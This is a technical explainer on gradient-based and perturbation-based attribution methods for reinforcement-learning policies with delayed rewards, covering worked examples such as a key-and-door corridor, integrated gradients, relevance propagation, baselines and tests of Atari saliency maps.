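# Gradient-Based Attribution for Sequential Decision Policies with Delayed Rewards

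## Policies, delayed rewards and what an importance score can mean

Attribution methods score how much each input, internal component or time step mattered to something a model did. Researchers built most of them for models that make one prediction and stop. The usual example is an image classifier, which predicts a label, and the attribution method gives every pixel a score. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from derivatives, which measure how much the output would change per small change in an input. They either report that rate directly or average it in some way.

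A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, chooses its actions. Each action changes the situation in which the policy chooses next, and the reward may come much later. We can therefore ask both why the agent took an action and why things turned out as they did. The answers can differ completely, and it is easy to compute one and mistake it for the other.

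### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the usual setting. An agent acts in an environment, the environment returns numerical rewards, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect more of them. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, break down into features,

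$$s = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n),$$

each of them a number that describes something the agent observes, such as the velocity of a vehicle. The agent draws an action $A_t$ from its policy,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s),$$

and the environment responds with a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. One run from a starting state to a terminal state is an episode: $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \ldots, S_T$. When the policy is a neural network, $\pi$ is a differentiable function of the features, and gradient-based attribution depends on that. The environment usually offers no such derivative.

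The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 1$ a late reward counts as much as a prompt one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away keeps only $0.99^{100} \approx 1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its weight, a figure that Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, work out to show what discounting costs. It makes learning less noisy, and in exchange distant consequences hardly register.

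Because actions and environments can both be random, most of the theory deals in expected returns. The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state, and the action value $Q$ is the expected return from a state after a particular action, which comes to the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, on average:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(S_{t+1}) \,\big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\big].$$

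Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The superscript matters in all three. Change what the policy does later and the value of an action now changes with it, even if the action and the state stay the same. A trained agent, moreover, rarely has the true $V^\pi$. It has an estimate $\hat V$, typically the output of another network, and that estimate can be wrong.

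### What makes a reward delayed

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) calls an outcome delayed when many steps separate it from the action that strongly influenced it. The survey describes two ways this can happen. In some tasks, the early action helps only if the right sequence of further actions follows. For example, a key is useful only if the agent goes on to open the door. In other tasks, the agent's later actions make little difference, and the outcome just takes a long time to appear.

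Delay is different from sparsity, although researchers often confuse the two, according to the survey. Actions in a delayed task may affect the outcome constantly but with a lag, whereas actions in a sparse task seldom affect it at all.

In the survey's smallest example, the first move alone decides whether the episode will end in a reward, and all later moves are equally good. The state's features and the policy's weights explain why the policy chose a particular later move, but the reward in a successful episode depends on the first move, many steps earlier. An attribution method that uses only the later step cannot identify that cause, however well it explains the later move. Most methods for credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions earned a reward) rely on closeness in time, so they tend to credit the last few actions before the reward, which in this task did nothing to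 earn it.

### A key, a corridor and a door

In a small example task, an agent starts in a room and picks up a key with probability 0.5 on its second step. It then walks 20 steps down a corridor to a door, whether or not it has the key. At the door, it earns a reward of 1 if it holds the key and 0 otherwise. There are no other rewards, and the return is undiscounted. The state has two features, the agent's position and "holds key", which is 1 or 0.

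At the second step, $V = 0.5$. Picking up the key has $Q = 1$ and leaving it has $Q = 0$, so their advantages are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. In the corridor, the value is 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantage of walking on is 0 at each of the 20 steps because the policy always walks on, so the action's value equals the policy's average. Walking still matters, since an agent that stopped halfway would earn nothing. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of the key when the agent picks it up would be only $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

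The task is a simplified version of Key-to-Door, which Hung and colleagues used to study credit over long delays. In the original, the agent can fetch a key in one phase, collects apples in the next, and can open a door at the end only if it has the key. The apples also give rewards, and the more these vary, the harder it is for a learning algorithm to pick out the effect of the key. *Decision Transformer* (2021) uses a variant with an empty middle room and a yes-or-no reward at the door, which is very close to the corridor. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) keeps the apple phase, which lasts 90 of an episode's 120 steps, but gives the agent an explicit "has key" input. *Look Back* (November 2026) still tests credit assignment on a linear version with random distractor rewards between key and door.

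### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues divide what one might explain about an agent into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the probability of an action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. They define the outcome as the expected return $V^\pi(s)$ that the agent achieves. A prediction is an estimate $\hat V(s)$ of that return, made by the agent or an observer.

Their illustration is a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but a left turn would have reached the destination by a route of the same length. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arrival adds 10, so the expected return is 8 whether the car follows the sign or turns at random. The sign therefore explains the turn but none of the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map. The expected return there is 9 if the car follows the sign and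 4 if it turns at random, so the same kind of feature now accounts for 5 points of return.

Outcome scores and prediction scores can also differ, as in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is 0 from every position. Because the expected return never varies, no square helps to predict it, and every prediction score is 0. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks in that line get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

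Beechey and colleagues point to several earlier studies that ran a standard attribution package on a value function. The resulting scores explain a prediction, and anyone who reads them as reasons for the agent's behaviour may misunderstand the agent. The field also has no shared classification scheme that would expose this mistake. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and reports no consensus on how to classify them. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides the methods differently, partly by whether they score features of an observation or time steps in an episode. Either can be scored against any of the three targets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek,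 2025) adds a practical reason why outcomes get less attention: expected return builds up over a possibly endless run of decisions, whereas most attribution tools are designed for a single output.

### Changing the report or changing the world

Naming the target does not fully settle what an importance score means. When we say that a feature mattered, we compare what happened with what would have happened if the feature had been different. For an agent, "different" can mean two things.

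Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to an ordinary prediction model. The two normally agree, but one can change the input without changing the object. This is an input intervention, and it is enough for a single prediction because the model's output depends only on its input. An agent's return also depends on the world. A state intervention changes the world itself, so that later states change too.

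For agents, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the input intervention an exact form. The policy receives an altered state $\nu(s)$ and acts on it, drawing its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment moves on from the true state $s$. A misreport can still do damage. Their picture is a car with a faulty location reading that steers into a wall. But all the damage has to pass through the agent's actions, and they prove a bound to match:

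$$\max_s \left[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\right] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_{s,\,\hat s} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the value under the worst allowed misreporting, $\hat s$ ranges over the allowed misreports of $s$, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical. The constant $\alpha$ is $2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest possible reward. If no misreport changes the action probabilities, the loss in value is 0. Otherwise the bound is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with a largest reward of 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, so a total variation distance of only 0.001 gives an upper bound of nearly 20 on the loss.

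Now take the agent halfway down the corridor with the key in its hand, and ask how much "holds key" matters.

| Quantity to explain | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of walking on | The policy's "holds key" input, by a small amount (the gradient) | 0 |
| Return | The policy's input reads "no key", but the agent still has it | 0 |
| Return | The key disappears | −1 |
| Accurate value function | The key disappears | −1 |
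| Accurate value function | Its input reads "no key", but the agent still has it | −1 |

The gradient is 0 because the policy walks on with or without the key. Misreporting to the policy whether the agent has the key doesn't change the reward either, because the agent still takes the same actions and reaches the same door with the same key. Removing the key itself eliminates the whole reward. The policy is the same in both cases, so measuring its output in the corridor more finely would not reveal that the key is worth 1.

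The value function does reveal it. As the bottom row shows, giving the value function a false "no key" input drops its forecast to 0, although the agent still opens the door and collects its reward. The drop of 1 is informative about the return only because the forecast would be correct in a corridor where the key really was missing. We can reasonably expect this of a learned estimate here, since half of all episodes pass through the corridor without a key. If the policy had always picked up the key, the training data would contain no such corridor, and the estimate there could be anything. The size of the drop also depends on the discount factor and the comparison used. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps left to walk, it is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. If the comparison is with not knowing whether the agent has the key, rather than knowing that it doesn't, the undiscounted drop is 0.5.

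The full-sized task gave a similar result. Hung and colleagues note that the best move in the last phase is towards the door, whatever happened before, but that their agent still read from its memory of the first phase at that point to predict the return. When they took the gradient of the value prediction with respect to the pixels of a first-phase image, the key stood out. This evidence is one shaded picture rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the corridor example.

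Beechey and colleagues' outcome score would not capture the key's value in the corridor. It credits a feature only with the return it brings through the agent's choices, and a policy that walks on regardless earns the same return of 1 when "holds key" is hidden from it. The label "outcome" alone therefore doesn't fully specify what a score measures.

Observing a feature also differs from setting it. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the agent takes the key. The lamp and the reward would then go together in every episode, although switching the lamp off would change nothing at the door. Janzing and colleagues give a similar example with two inputs that are always equal. Their function returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but a method that fills in missing inputs from the ones it has observed gives $x_2$ a score of $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never 0 when the inputs are 0 or 1. They conclude that one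 should set inputs rather than condition on them. Beechey and colleagues mostly condition anyway, because they worry that setting features independently produces states that cannot occur (a key in hand and the lamp dark), and that a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Both objections seem right, so neither approach is a safe default, and the choice between them should be stated.

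Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest stating what an importance score of zero would mean. A zero derivative means that the function is flat in that feature at that point. A zero in the causal sense means that no intervention on the feature would change the distribution of the outcome. In the corridor, the derivative of the policy's action with respect to "holds key" is zero, but intervening on that feature can change the distribution of the return. So the key can have importance 0 for the action and importance 1 for the return. Raskutti and colleagues add that researchers should not swap methods or benchmark them against each other unless they know that the methods share a notion of zero. For a policy with delayed rewards, readers can interpret a score only if they know both the quantity it explains and the intervention behind it.

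## Attributing a single action to its inputs

The simplest thing to explain about an agent is a single action. In state $s$, the policy gives action $a$ some probability, and we want to score how much each feature of the state contributes to that probability. The calculation doesn't involve the environment, so methods designed for classifiers need hardly any changes, with actions taking the place of labels.

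A policy network with a finite set of actions usually ends in two stages. Its last layer computes one number per action, the logit $z_a(s)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}.$$

Suppose there are two features and two actions, A and B. The logit of A is $4x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the logit of B is always 0. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the policy takes action A with probability $\sigma(4x_1 + 0.5x_2)$. This probability is 0.5 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 0.989 at $x = (1,1)$, where the logit is 4.5. The two features together raise the probability by 0.489, and the first has eight times the weight of the second.

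### The Jacobian and gradient times input

The Jacobian of the logits is the table of all their partial derivatives,

$$J_{ai} = \frac{\partial z_a(s)}{\partial s_i}.$$

Gradient-based attribution takes a state and returns a matrix of signed sensitivities, with one row per action and one column per feature. Researchers usually look only at the row for the chosen action, and when the features are pixels, they display that row as a heat map called a saliency map. Computing one row requires a forward pass and a backward pass through the network, and each additional row requires another backward pass.

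The derivative of a probability follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial s_i} = \pi(a \mid s)\left[\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial s_i} - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial s_i}\right].$$

With two actions and B's logit fixed, the gradient of A's probability $p$ with respect to a feature is $p(1-p)$ times the feature's weight. At $p = 0.989$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.011, so the gradients are 0.043 and 0.005. They are small because the sigmoid saturates near 1, where a small change in either feature has almost no effect. Yet the features raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.989.

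The gradient can also be zero for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0,u)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. This flattening, called saturation, is a common problem for policies that have learned a task well, because they are often nearly certain of their actions.

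Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature,

$$s_i \, \frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial s_i},$$

where $F$ is whichever output we want to explain. It costs the same two passes. People who work with linear models have long multiplied coefficients by feature values to see what each feature adds, and this is the same calculation with the gradient as the coefficient. If $F$ is linear with no constant term, the products add up to the output exactly. For the saturated probability they add up to 0.049, a tenth of the actual rise.

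SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, which makes maps less speckled but doesn't help much with saturation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used 20 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With that much noise, the expected gradient for $x_1$ in the example rises only from 0.043 to about 0.047, because nearly all the noisy copies still lie on the flat part of the curve.

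### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient along the whole way from a baseline $s'$ to the actual input. The integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s) = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The method takes in a state, a baseline and a choice of output, and returns one signed contribution per feature. In the example the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the logit is $4.5\alpha$. For the first feature this gives

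$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 4\,\sigma'(4.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{4}{4.5}\,\big[\sigma(4.5) - \sigma(0)\big] = 0.435,$$

and the same calculation with 0.5 in place of 4 gives 0.054 for the second. Most of both scores comes from the start of the path, where the sigmoid is steep.

The two scores add up to 0.489, the whole rise in probability. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(s) = F(s) - F(s').$$

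It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it is what entitles us to call the scores contributions rather than sensitivities.

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues' summation formula starts one step along the path and ends at the input. In the example, it gives a total of 0.462 with 20 points, about 5.5 per cent too low, and 0.484 with 100. With a single point it gives 0.049, because one-point integrated gradients with a zero baseline is gradient times input.

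Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises by 1 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole rise to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. Switching the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

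They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give corrected versions, in which integrated gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies a given set of axioms. One such set consists of completeness, linearity, a score of zero for features the function ignores, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. These results justify the way the method splits credit among features only for readers who accept the axioms.

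### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't differentiate the network as a whole. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons one layer down, then divides each of their shares among the layer below, and so on to the inputs. The general rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer and $R_i$ that of neuron $i$ in the lower one. In the basic version, $q_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight that connects it to $j$. The shares of each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP returns one score per input, for the price of a forward pass and a modified backward pass.

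When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores become very large. A common fix is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains that the constant absorbs some of the relevance, so the total is only approximately preserved.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP with the $\varepsilon$ rule is equivalent to gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. In that case, it must fail on flat regions in the same way, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP in general with avoiding this failure.

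Other rules give different attributions. For Atari games, Beylier and colleagues counted only positive contributions, and in the first layer they used squared weights, $q_{ij} = w_{ij}^2$. In the example, the basic rule splits the logit of 4.5 into 4 and 0.5, while the squared-weight rule splits it into 4.43 and 0.07. The squared-weight rule doesn't use the feature values, so it would give the same shares if $x_2$ were a hundred times smaller and the logit were unchanged.

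Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. When two networks compute the same function with different internal structures, their gradients are identical, but their LRP scores can differ, and they show a pair of networks for which this happens at the same input. This is a serious fault if the scores are supposed to describe the policy as a function from states to actions, but less serious if they are supposed to describe the computation inside one particular network.

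DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline and approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, however, the approximation fails in recurrent networks that multiply activations together. Many policies with memory use such networks.

### Blurring part of the observation

Jacobian maps were the main visual tool for deep reinforcement learning agents until Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, judged their quality poor and proposed an alternative. They point out that a gradient may correspond to a physically meaningless change in the pixels. Their method instead makes one meaningful change at a time. It blurs a small region of the current frame, which adds uncertainty about what is there, and measures how much the policy's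 logits change.

The blurred version of frame $I_t$ around pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j).$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert z(I_{1:t}) - z(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2,$$

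where $z$ is the vector of all logits, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame blurred. Anything the agent's memory has kept from earlier frames is intact. The method takes in the frames and returns one non-negative number per location. It needs no derivatives, but it does need a forward pass for every location. Greydanus and colleagues therefore scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which on their 80-by-80 frames comes to 256 blurred passes instead of 6,400.

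For small changes, $z(I) - z(I')$ is approximately the Jacobian times the change in the pixels. The blur score is therefore roughly half the squared length of a directional derivative, in a direction the researcher chooses. Squaring removes the sign and gives a region with twice the effect four times the score.

The norm covers all the actions, which Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, identify as a weakness. Say three actions have logits 5, 0 and −5, and blurring some region raises the last to −1. The score is 8, yet the probability of the chosen action falls only from 0.993 to 0.991. Two other perturbation methods focus on the chosen action. Occlusion covers a patch with a fixed colour and records the drop in that action's output. SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) starts from the drop $\Delta p$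 in its probability and, in the form given by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computes

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The factor $K$ is 1 if the perturbation doesn't change the relative preferences among the other actions, and shrinks the more they change. In the three-action case, SARFA gives about 0.005.

Greydanus and colleagues also adapted their score to the agent's memory vector. Shrinking the vector by 1 per cent changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout. As they acknowledge, the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the result doesn't show that the policy depends on memory in particular.

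Here are the scores for the two-feature policy, with "remove" meaning that the feature is set to 0:

| Method | Output explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Probability | 0.043 | 0.005 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | Probability | 0.043 | 0.005 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | Probability | 0.435 | 0.054 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | Logit | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| LRP, basic rule | Logit | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
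| LRP, squared weights | Logit | 4.43 | 0.07 | 64 |
| Remove one feature, record the drop | Probability | 0.367 | 0.007 | 52 |
| Remove one feature, half the squared change | Both logits | 8 | 0.125 | 64 |

Every method ranks $x_1$ first, so saturation here distorts the size of the gradients but not their order. However, some methods rate $x_2$ about an eighth as important as $x_1$, while others rate it negligible. Removing $x_2$ alone lowers the sigmoid's output by only 0.007 because the logit is still 4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A score computed by removing one feature measures what that feature adds when all the others are present.

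### Logit, probability or continuous action

The choice of output can also change the order of the features. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged in every state, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the gradient of A's logit becomes $(4, 10.5)$, so $x_2$ now appears more important. The blur-style scores also reverse order, becoming 8 for $x_1$ and about 105 for $x_2$.

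Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs can produce classifiers with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients. Gradients of the probabilities don't have this problem, but they vanish near saturation. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend logits for methods that depend on the gradient at a single point, and probabilities for integrated gradients and similar methods.

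Experiments don't back up Lerma and Lucas. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while neither logits nor probabilities were consistently better for plain gradient methods. Class activation maps, which weight a network's internal image features, did better with probabilities, although Lerma and Lucas expected them to suffer from vanishing gradients.

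For policies there is a third option that avoids both problems, the difference between two logits:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

In the difference between two actions' logits, anything added to both cancels, and the softmax can't saturate the difference. It does require naming the alternative action $b$. That may be an advantage, since Chen and colleagues object that ordinary attribution explains the chosen action without explaining why the agent preferred it to the others. Probability maps already contain such comparisons. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the probability version of Grad-CAM, a widely used image map, is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit map and those of the other classes. When the policy is nearly certain, saturation makes all these weights tiny.

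Some agents have no logits, such as a deep Q-network, which estimates $Q$ for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Since $Q = V + A$, where $V$ is the value of the state and $A$ is the advantage of the action, a feature can score highly by raising $V$, which raises $Q$ equally for every action. Huber and colleagues therefore use $A$ to explain the choice of action.

For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, a common policy draws the action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed variance. Beechey and colleagues propose to explain the mean. The scores are then in units of the action, and a robot with several joints gets a separate set for each. The probability density of the action actually taken would be a poor substitute, as the gradient of its logarithm is

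$$\frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

If a policy draws its action $a$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the input features is $\frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2} \nabla_s \mu(s)$, which is 0 for every feature if the agent takes its average action. Continuous outputs can also saturate. The simulated arm that Beylier and colleagues studied has 26 muscle outputs, each passed through a function that levels off at −1 and 1.

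Researchers can also unintentionally explain something other than the action. Beylier and colleagues measured changes in the last hidden layer when they computed gradient and blur maps to compare with LRP. In two of their four algorithms, that layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so a feature could stand out in those maps even if it affects only the value estimate.

### Choosing a baseline

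Integrated gradients requires an explicit baseline, and the other methods often have an implicit one, such as zero for gradient times input or the blurred frame for Greydanus and colleagues' method. The baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Integrated gradients always gives a score of 0 to a feature that equals its baseline value, since $s_i - s'_i = 0$.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows how a baseline can hide an important feature, using the example of a patient whose blood sugar is recorded as 0. That level would be fatal, but with a baseline of all zeros it gets no importance. Likewise, a black baseline image gives black pixels a score of 0, even if they make up the object. Many Atari games have a nearly black background, so black roughly represents the absence of objects, but a game with dark objects would need a different baseline.

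There are two main recommendations for choosing a neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal, such as a black image, and gives an output near zero. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend an input on the decision boundary, where the network favors no output over another. For a policy with 18 actions these nearly coincide, because equal probabilities are about 0.06 each. With two actions they differ, because the baseline $(0,0)$ is on the boundary but gives a probability of 0.5. The baseline $(-1,-1)$ gives a probability of 0.011, and the features account for a rise of 0.978 from there, split into 0.869 and 0.109.

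Being on the boundary isn't enough to settle the answer, because a boundary has many points:

| Baseline | Probability there | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.054 |
| $(-0.125, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.489 | 0 |
| $(1, -8)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.489 |

All three satisfy completeness, so Morasso and colleagues search for points on the boundary and then apply a further criterion to select one for each input. The last row also shows why a baseline should be a state the agent could plausibly meet. If $x_2$ never goes below 0, explaining a change from $-8$ to 1 is not useful.

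A continuous action has no decision boundary to use as a reference. Beylier and colleagues had a natural reference in the arm task, where an output of 0 leaves the muscle's activation unchanged. In other tasks the average state is a popular baseline, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that this state may never occur. Its test system is a chaotic model with three variables that moves around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables get little importance near the centre.

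An alternative is to draw many baselines from a distribution, such as the states the agent visits, and average the scores. A feature then no longer scores zero just because it matches a single baseline, but the points between a baseline and the input may still be impossible states. A path from "no key" to "key" passes through half a key, and training does not determine how the network responds to that.

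The baseline can be chosen to limit which inputs receive attribution. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) applies integrated gradients to a transformer agent that takes a record of earlier experience as input. The output being attributed is the agent's score for the best action, and the baseline is the same record with the actions set to zero. Only the recorded actions differ between the input and the baseline, so only they can receive nonzero attributions. The attributions therefore can't show whether the recorded states mattered.

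### Where the scores stop

Chen and colleagues noticed that food and ghosts far from Pac-Man can get very high scores, though the agent would need many moves to reach them. A single-action score doesn't indicate whether such a feature affects the next turn or a plan whose reward comes much later. They supplied the missing information by hand, with a function that measures how far each object is from the agent.

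The attribution formulas contain the policy network, one state (with any remembered frames) and perhaps a baseline, but neither the next state nor the reward. Suppose someone rewires the door at the end of the corridor so that it gives a reward of 1 to an agent without the key and 0 to an agent with it. Picking up the key is now a mistake, and the return from every state in the corridor changes. But if the policy's weights stay the same, every attribution score for every action it takes also stays the same.

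## What tests of saliency maps for game-playing agents found

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps of Breakout agents often highlight the area around a gap in the wall, known as a tunnel. Concluding from this that the agent is aiming for the tunnel assumes that the network's output depends on those pixels and that the dependence amounts to a strategy for scoring points. Researchers began to test both assumptions around 2020, and the early results were mostly discouraging.

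### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. The 11 papers made 46 claims. All 46 treated salient areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only 3 of the 46 claims were accompanied by a further experiment, and none of those 3 were among the 21 claims based on Jacobian maps.

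One of the three experiments tested whether a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues proposed writing every claim based on a saliency map in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then test the claim by changing the game in a way that should leave the representation intact and checking whether the saliency map still fits the claim. Atrey and colleagues ran such tests in Toybox, a version of the Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They trained agents on two games and made maps with three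 methods: the Jacobian, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency, which masks a whole object and records the change in output.

### Moved bricks, false scores and nearby enemies

In the first case study, Atrey and colleagues tested the tunnel claim by shifting the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel with them. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the tunnel in its new place, but the saliency faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The agent had not learned about tunnels in general, but the map may have been accurate, since a network could respond to a tunnel in one place and not in another.

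The second case study used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle learn to use the score as a guide to its next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play, averaging over 50 runs. All four alterations changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score remained about as salient as before. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency:

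| Alteration to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues report object-saliency correlations from 0.041 to 0.274, the largest of which accounts for only 8 per cent of the variance. Three of the four have p-values below 0.001 and only the one for the fixed score is insignificant, although they write that the correlations were insignificant for all but one alteration. Those p-values seem to treat the 1,000 time steps as independent, which they are not, so they exaggerate the certainty. When an agent died early, the analysis also froze its reward and set its saliency to 0, which can produce a correlation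 by itself. The correlations are weak, but the data don't show that they are absent.

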